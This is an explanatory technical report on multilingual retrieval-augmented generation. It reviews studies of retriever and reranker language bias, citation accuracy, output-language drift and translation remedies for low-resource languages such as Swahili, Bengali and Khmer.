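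The advantage was even larger for another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that the agent's accuracy was about 34% with BM25, 49% with a 4-billion-parameter dense retriever and 66% after that retriever was trained further to use the agent's reasoning.

A failed search is probably more likely to harm the answer in a low-resource language. A small collection is less likely to repeat a fact, and the model's memory and repeated searching are probably less reliable too. The news experiment can't test this because Chinese, Persian and Russian all have plenty of text, so its weak correlations are poor evidence that retrieval quality matters little in a language like Yoruba.

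### Which score to use

Recall of gold passages, counted over as many passages as the prompt will hold, is a sensible score for questions with a single answer. The labels should mark the passage, not just the document. In the French study, the share of labelled words that the search returned correlated with human grades at 0.35, while document-level recall correlated at only 0.05. The documents averaged over 1,100 words, so a search could easily find the right document but return the wrong part of it.

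For questions that need several facts, the retrieval score should measure whether the search found all of them. α-nDCG suits long reports, but someone has to list the facts and mark which documents contain them, which is a lot of work in a language with few annotators.

None of these scores penalises irrelevant passages that mislead the model. Trappolini and colleagues propose one that does, called UDCG:

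UDCG = σ( (1/k) · Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) · Σ u⁻ )

Here k is the number of passages, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For a relevant passage, u⁺ is the probability that the model answers when given that passage alone. For an irrelevant passage, u⁻ is the negative of that probability, and γ is normally 1/3. If one relevant passage has a probability of 0.9 and four irrelevant passages have probabilities of 0.1 each, the score is 0.54. If the irrelevant passages have probabilities of 0.8 each instead, the score falls to 0.49, although recall is the same.

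On five English datasets, UDCG improved the correlation with answer accuracy by up to 36% compared with traditional metrics. Calculating it requires running a model on every passage, and the score depends on the model used, so a score from a model that handles Amharic well may not apply to one that handles it poorly.

Evaluations of search agents also need to check whether the agents open the documents they find. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two agents received a misleading hint with each of 100 questions. Increasing the number of results per search from five to 20 raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 points. However, the agents opened those documents no more often, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

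*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared 450 system configurations and found that the components that improved nDCG@10 were not the same as those that improved faithfulness. Faithfulness measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, so an answer that accurately repeats a wrong passage can get a perfect score. A developer who wants correct answers should compare the system's answers with known correct ones, at least for the two or three retrievers with the best search scores.

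## Whole-system tests in low-resource languages

Suppose a user types the Swahili query "urefu wa bwawa la Kariba" ("height of the Kariba Dam") into an assistant that searches the Swahili and English Wikipedias together. The search may not find a passage that gives the height, or it may find one but rank it too low to reach the prompt because of its language. If the passage does reach the prompt, the model may still misread it, cite a different one or answer in English.

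Losses at the three steps compound. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, only 51% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) get a usable answer from the retrieved text. Researchers have measured the later steps separately, but mostly in languages with plenty of text. There is much less evidence from Swahili, Bengali, Telugu and Khmer.

### Which translation the retriever ranks first

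When a collection contains the same passage in several languages, a retriever has to rank one version first. In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 33 retrievers on three sets of translated passages, including XQuAD (12 languages) and Belebele (122 language versions). Their "language preference rate" is the share of queries for which the version in the query's language scores higher than all its translations. The table gives percentages, with nDCG multiplied by 100.

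| Retriever | XQuAD, nDCG@20 | XQuAD, preference rate | XQuAD, right passage and language first | Belebele, preference rate | Belebele, right passage and language first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 | 39.3 | 28.7 |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 69.9 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 62.8 | 50.3 |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 98.8 | 87.2 | 89.8 | 50.0 |

BM25's low nDCG is misleading here. All 12 language versions of a passage count as relevant, so a retriever that finds only the version in the query's language scores low. BM25 ranked that version in its top 20 for 98.6% of XQuAD queries. A user who reads only Thai could be better off with BM25 than with BGE-M3, even though BGE-M3's nDCG is almost four times as high.

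A strong preference for the query's language isn't always useful. As Jang and colleagues note, bilingual users may be happy with either version, and the best information may exist only in another language. Such gaps are common for low-resource languages. If the Swahili Wikipedia doesn't give the height of the dam, a retriever that strongly favours Swahili could fill the list with irrelevant Swahili passages and push out the English passage that gives the height. The experiment can't measure this loss because every query has a relevant passage in its own language.

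### What the reranker leaves out

A reranker can add its own language preference. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, used BGE-M3 to retrieve 50 passages per question from Wikipedias in 13 languages, then had a reranker keep five. They used about 2,700 Natural Questions queries and their translations. With the BGE reranker, about 60% of the selected passages were in English or the query's language. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 70%.)

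That share alone does not show a fault, because the best passages may be in those languages. To check, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 candidates by language, wrote a separate answer from the top five in each language, and kept the highest-scoring answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, scored by how many three-character sequences from the correct answer appear in the model's answer.

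| Question language | Five passages from the BGE reranker | Best single-language set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Finnish | 58.1 | 73.4 |
| Arabic | 32.7 | 53.6 |
| Thai | 26.4 | 44.1 |
| Average, 13 languages | 48.9 | 63.6 |

The passages behind the best answers were spread over many languages. When the question was who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, for example, the reranker's top five passages were in the query's language but uninformative, and the useful evidence was at rank 10.

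The 14.7-point gap overstates what a better reranker could achieve, because the comparison picks the best of several answers after checking them against the correct one. If five sets of passages each had an independent 10% chance of producing a correct answer by luck, at least one would do so 41% of the time. Splitting the candidates into random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from extra attempts.

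The estimated ideal mix of languages has a similar weakness. When several languages tie for the best answer, each gets an equal share of the credit. If a question is easy enough to answer from passages in any language, the useful evidence therefore looks spread across languages, even though the reranker's choice of language did no harm.

Wang and colleagues then trained the rerankers on passages that had helped four language models give good answers. For the BGE reranker, this cut the distance between its language mix and the estimated ideal from 0.203 to 0.090, but Llama's score rose by only one point, to 49.9. For the Qwen3 reranker, the distance fell only from 0.141 to 0.129, yet Llama's score rose by 2.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing better passages rather than from balancing the languages.

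This before-and-after test isolates the effect of reranking, since the candidates and the answering models stayed the same. It provides less evidence about low-resource languages, because none of the 13 languages has especially little text.

### Whether the model cites the right document

Even when a passage is in the prompt, a model can favor one in another language. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 270 English questions, each with a few relevant English documents. OpenAI's o3 wrote short reports that cited the documents, and after automatic checks, 792 statements with well-supported citations remained. The researchers then asked six open-weight models which document each statement should cite.

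For each statement, they translated only the correct document and left the others in English. The table shows the percentage of correct citations. The last column comes from a further test in which all the documents were in Swahili.

| Model | English | Spanish | Bengali | Swahili | All documents in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 30.4 | 39.2 |
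| Aya 23 8B | 60.0 | 49.1 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0 | 77.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 76.3 |

Translating the correct document into Spanish lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points, into Bengali by 18 and into Swahili by 24. Ki and colleagues interpret this as a preference for English, but a model could also miss the right document because it has trouble matching an English statement to Swahili text.

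The last column helps separate these explanations. When all the documents are in Swahili, no English document competes with the correct one, yet accuracy is still 17 points below the English level on average. So about 7 of the 24 points seem to come from competition with English documents. Much of the rest probably comes from difficulty matching across languages. When the question, statement and documents were all in Swahili, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 90% of the time, although those statements came from different reports.

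Results for questions in other languages also showed that the preference is not always for English. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and the others were in English. Gemma 3 27B answered 90% of Swahili questions correctly in that condition, but 81% when the correct document was in English and the others were in Swahili.

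### Irrelevant English against relevant Swahili

Ki and colleagues also tested whether a passage's language could outweigh its relevance when models choose what to cite. They gave the models 231 English questions from MIRACL, each with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. One question was about the length of the Omo River in Ethiopia. The relevant passage, translated into Korean, gave the length as 760 km, but the model cited the irrelevant English passage, which described the rivers that join to form the Omo.

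Such mistakes were not the norm. The table shows how often each model cited the relevant passage when the irrelevant one was in English.

| Model | Relevant passage in English | In Bengali | In Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.1 | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 73.6 | 62.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.1 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.4 | 90.5 | 88.7 |
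| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.1 |

Across all eight translated languages, most drops were under 7 points, and accuracy rose in 6 of the 48 comparisons. The largest drop was 17 points, for Aya 23 in Swahili, which that model doesn't officially support. Even Aya cited the relevant Swahili passage more than half the time, so the paper's claim that language outweighs relevance is too strong.

These experiments isolate the effect of the document's language by keeping the content and the statement the same. They test only which document the model cites, not whether it would have written a correct statement.

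### English passages or passages in the user's language

When a system has the same evidence in two languages, experiments conflict on which version it should give the model. Jang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the gold passages for XQuAD's questions, either in English or in the question's language. For non-English questions, the model was consistently more accurate, and much more likely to answer in the question's language, when the passage was in that language. A chart shows substantial differences on both measures, but the paper gives no exact figures.

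Anugraha and colleagues found the opposite in their test with pictures. Models could do much worse when the correct text was in a low-resource language than when it was in English.

The scoring may explain much of this conflict. Jang and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in English to a Thai question would usually count as wrong. The picture questions were multiple choice, so a model could choose the right option without writing in the user's language. The languages also differ, as XQuAD covers languages such as Greek, Hindi and Thai, which all have much more text than Amharic or Oromo.

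When the model reads a language poorly, English passages may therefore be better evidence, as long as the system can make the model answer in the user's language.

### Answers in the wrong language

Models often fail to do this, even when the prompt asks for it. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, translated 1,000 questions and their gold passages from each of three datasets into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the passages.

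On HotpotQA questions in Chinese, Llama 3 8B answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time when given Chinese passages but only 68.4% of the time when given English ones. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.212 to 0.086. When the model answered in the wrong language, it usually used English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian. The worked examples improved the answers but made the model use the wrong language more often. With Russian questions, they raised the average ROUGE score, another measure of overlap, from 0.193 to 0.373 but lowered the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%.

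Li and colleagues conclude that the models understand the passages but fail to stay in the user's language. To test this, they translated answers written in the wrong language back into the user's language. They also tried adjusting the model's word choices as it wrote. The table shows the results for Chinese questions with English passages.

| Method | Answers in Chinese | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
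| Instruction in the prompt | 68.4% | 0.182 | 0.086 |
| Translate stray answers into Chinese | 100% | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| Adjust word choices during writing | 90.6% | 0.306 | 0.155 |

Translating the answers recovered about 40% of the BLEU score lost by switching to English passages. Answering in the wrong language therefore explains part of the loss, but may not explain most of it. Word-overlap scores can exaggerate the remaining loss, because they give little credit to a correct name with a different Chinese spelling. GPT-4o graded 55% of the answers as matching the reference in meaning, so many were wrong regardless of language.

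From the fifth token on, the adjustment multiplies the model's scores for possible next tokens by 1.1 if they are in the target language and by 0.9 if they are in other languages. Banning other languages entirely worked less well, with a ROUGE score of 0.155, and cut the average length of the model's written reasoning from 104 tokens to 39.

The method may be hard to apply to many African languages because it sorts tokens by language using their script or simple rules based on the tokenizer. Script separates Chinese from English, but Swahili and English both use the Latin alphabet and share many short tokens. Amharic would be easier because it has its own script.

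### Official documents in Khmer

In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) built a complete system for Khmer, a language with little available text and no consistent word boundaries. The system searches more than 7,000 passages, mostly in Khmer, from official documents on telecommunications and information technology. Experts wrote the answers to 200 test questions.

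The table compares three dense retrievers. Finding the right document means returning any passage from it.

| Retriever | Right passage in top 3 | Right passage in top 10 | Right document in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Jina-v3 | 13.5% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Even the best retriever missed the labelled passage for more than 70% of questions. For 41.5% of them, it found the right document but the wrong part. Using larger passages or searching again within the best document might help more than retrieving more passages, since going from three to ten added only 10 points.

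Jina-v3 performed worst, although its top results had the highest average cosine similarity (0.759, compared with 0.704 for BGE-M3). A developer who sets a minimum similarity to filter out bad passages therefore needs a separate threshold for each retriever.

Ros and colleagues then gave BGE-M3's top three passages to five language models and scored the answers on three measures. Faithfulness is the share of statements in the answer that the retrieved passages support. Factual correctness measures how well the answer's statements match the expert answer, and answer similarity measures how close the vectors of the two answers are. GPT-4o-mini judged faithfulness and factual correctness.

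| Model | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.859 | 0.303 | 0.661 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | 0.846 | 0.352 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.780 | 0.380 | 0.648 |
| Sailor2 8B | 0.758 | 0.258 | 0.606 |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v2 8B | 0.556 | 0.217 | 0.766 |

The most faithful model was only third in factual correctness, probably because it often repeated passages that didn't answer the question.

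The choice of score also changes which model looks best. The paper's "answer correctness" averages factual correctness and similarity, which puts SeaLLMs first at 0.599, ahead of Qwen3 8B at 0.521. But two Khmer answers about the same regulation can have similar vectors even if one gives the wrong fee. Factual correctness is a better guide, although GPT-4o-mini may make mistakes in Khmer.

Ros and colleagues conclude that the choice of retriever strongly affects the answers. Their retrieval results make this plausible, but they did not test it, because all five models used the same retriever, BGE-M3. Running one model with all three retrievers would have isolated the effect.

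The test questions are meant to resemble those of ordinary citizens. However, none of the studies above observed people using a live service, where misspellings and follow-up questions could change the results.

### When retrieval makes Bengali and Telugu answers worse

In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested three small Qwen models with and without retrieval, a comparison the Khmer study lacks. They used XOR-TyDi QA, a set of factual questions that includes 427 in Bengali and 351 in Telugu. In the ordinary RAG setup, each model received three Wikipedia passages retrieved with Multilingual-E5-base, a small dense retriever.

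They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train the models to decide when and where to search. The trained system, called LcRL, searches in the question's language first, then in the other languages, then in English if it needs more. Its training covered all the languages below except Bengali and Telugu. The table gives answer scores out of 100 for Qwen3 8B.

| Question language | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | LcRL |
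|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 29.1 | 41.1 | 59.1 |
| Finnish | 27.0 | 44.1 | 63.1 |
| Russian | 22.9 | 36.6 | 48.2 |
| Japanese | 13.1 | 23.8 | 39.0 |
| Korean | 21.3 | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Bengali | 17.8 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Telugu | 16.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |

In Bengali and Telugu, Qwen3 8B did better without retrieval than with any of the eight methods that used or trained for it. Answering without retrieval was the best option in three of the six combinations of the three models and two languages. Ordinary RAG never beat it and tied with it once. With so few questions, some of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be.

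Scarce text can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary RAG also lowered the Korean score by 8 points. Poor search isn't an obvious cause in Bengali and Telugu either, since good encoders get some of their highest MIRACL scores in those languages, but this study used a smaller retriever and different questions. The models may also have misread the passages or answered in the wrong language. Averaged over all languages, ordinary RAG answered in the user's language only 65% to 75% of the time.

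The study can't separate these causes because it used one retriever throughout and, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, had no relevance labels to show whether the search had succeeded. Giving the models the correct passages in Bengali, and then in English, would show whether search or reading was the bigger problem.

LcRL's results also limit the paper's claim that its training carries over to new languages. The training carried over to Spanish, Portuguese and German on another dataset, but in Bengali and Telugu the 8B model would have done better without search.

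### Translation and wider searches

Developers can try to avoid these losses by translating the query or the passages, or by searching in more languages. Each option adds work and can introduce new errors.

| Remedy | Added work | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the query | One short translation per question | A wrong crop or drug name sends the whole search astray |
| Translate the passages | One translation of the whole collection, plus updates | A mistake becomes part of the evidence |
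| Search in several languages | More searches and a longer prompt | Sources conflict, or one language crowds out another |
| Rate each translation's quality | One rating per passage | A fluent mistranslation gets a high rating |
| Translate the answer | One translation per answer | A correct fact changes on its way to the user |

Translating the query takes the least work, but it helps only if the collection contains passages in the target language. BM25 found almost no matches for English queries among the Bengali farming passages. Searching an English collection avoids that problem, but the collection may not contain the local advice a farmer needs.

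**Translating the passages** as well as the query lets the whole search run in English. This greatly helped OpenAI's encoder on the Kinyarwanda test questions but lowered BM25's recall in Bengali, so it is most useful where the encoder handles the original language badly. Translating the 7,000 Khmer passages once would be cheap, but translating millions of news articles would not.

If a translation changes a dose from 5 ml to 50 ml, the answer and the cited passage will both contain the mistake. Linking to the original passage would let the user check the dose.

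**Searching in several languages** can find facts that are missing from sources in the user's language. Qi and colleagues compared two versions of another trained search agent, one of which could search in several languages over several rounds. That version scored 6 to 18 points higher on translated Natural Questions, depending on the model. In Bengali and Telugu, it scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.3 points higher, and Qwen3 8B still did better without retrieval.

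Adding languages to the collection can also make answers worse. Qi and colleagues found that every method except their own did much worse when the collection contained more than two languages. They attribute this to conflicting facts in different languages, but each added language also brings more irrelevant passages, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

**Rating translations** can make translated passages safer to use. Quality-aware translation tagging (QTT-RAG), which Wang and colleagues cite among earlier work that relies on translation, attaches a quality rating to each translated passage so that the model can give less weight to poor ones. A rating can't restore a fact that the translation has lost, and it may not show which passages the model will use badly. In the citation experiment, Ki and colleagues found almost no correlation between an automatic quality score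 for the translated document and correct citation (−0.08 to 0.04).

**Translating the answer** corrects the output language without changing the search. In the Chinese test by Li and colleagues, this was less effective than adjusting the model's word choices, but it needs no access to the model's internal scores. It would also work for Swahili, where the adjustment would have trouble telling Swahili from English. For a language with poor translation software, though, translation could turn a correct English answer into a wrong one.
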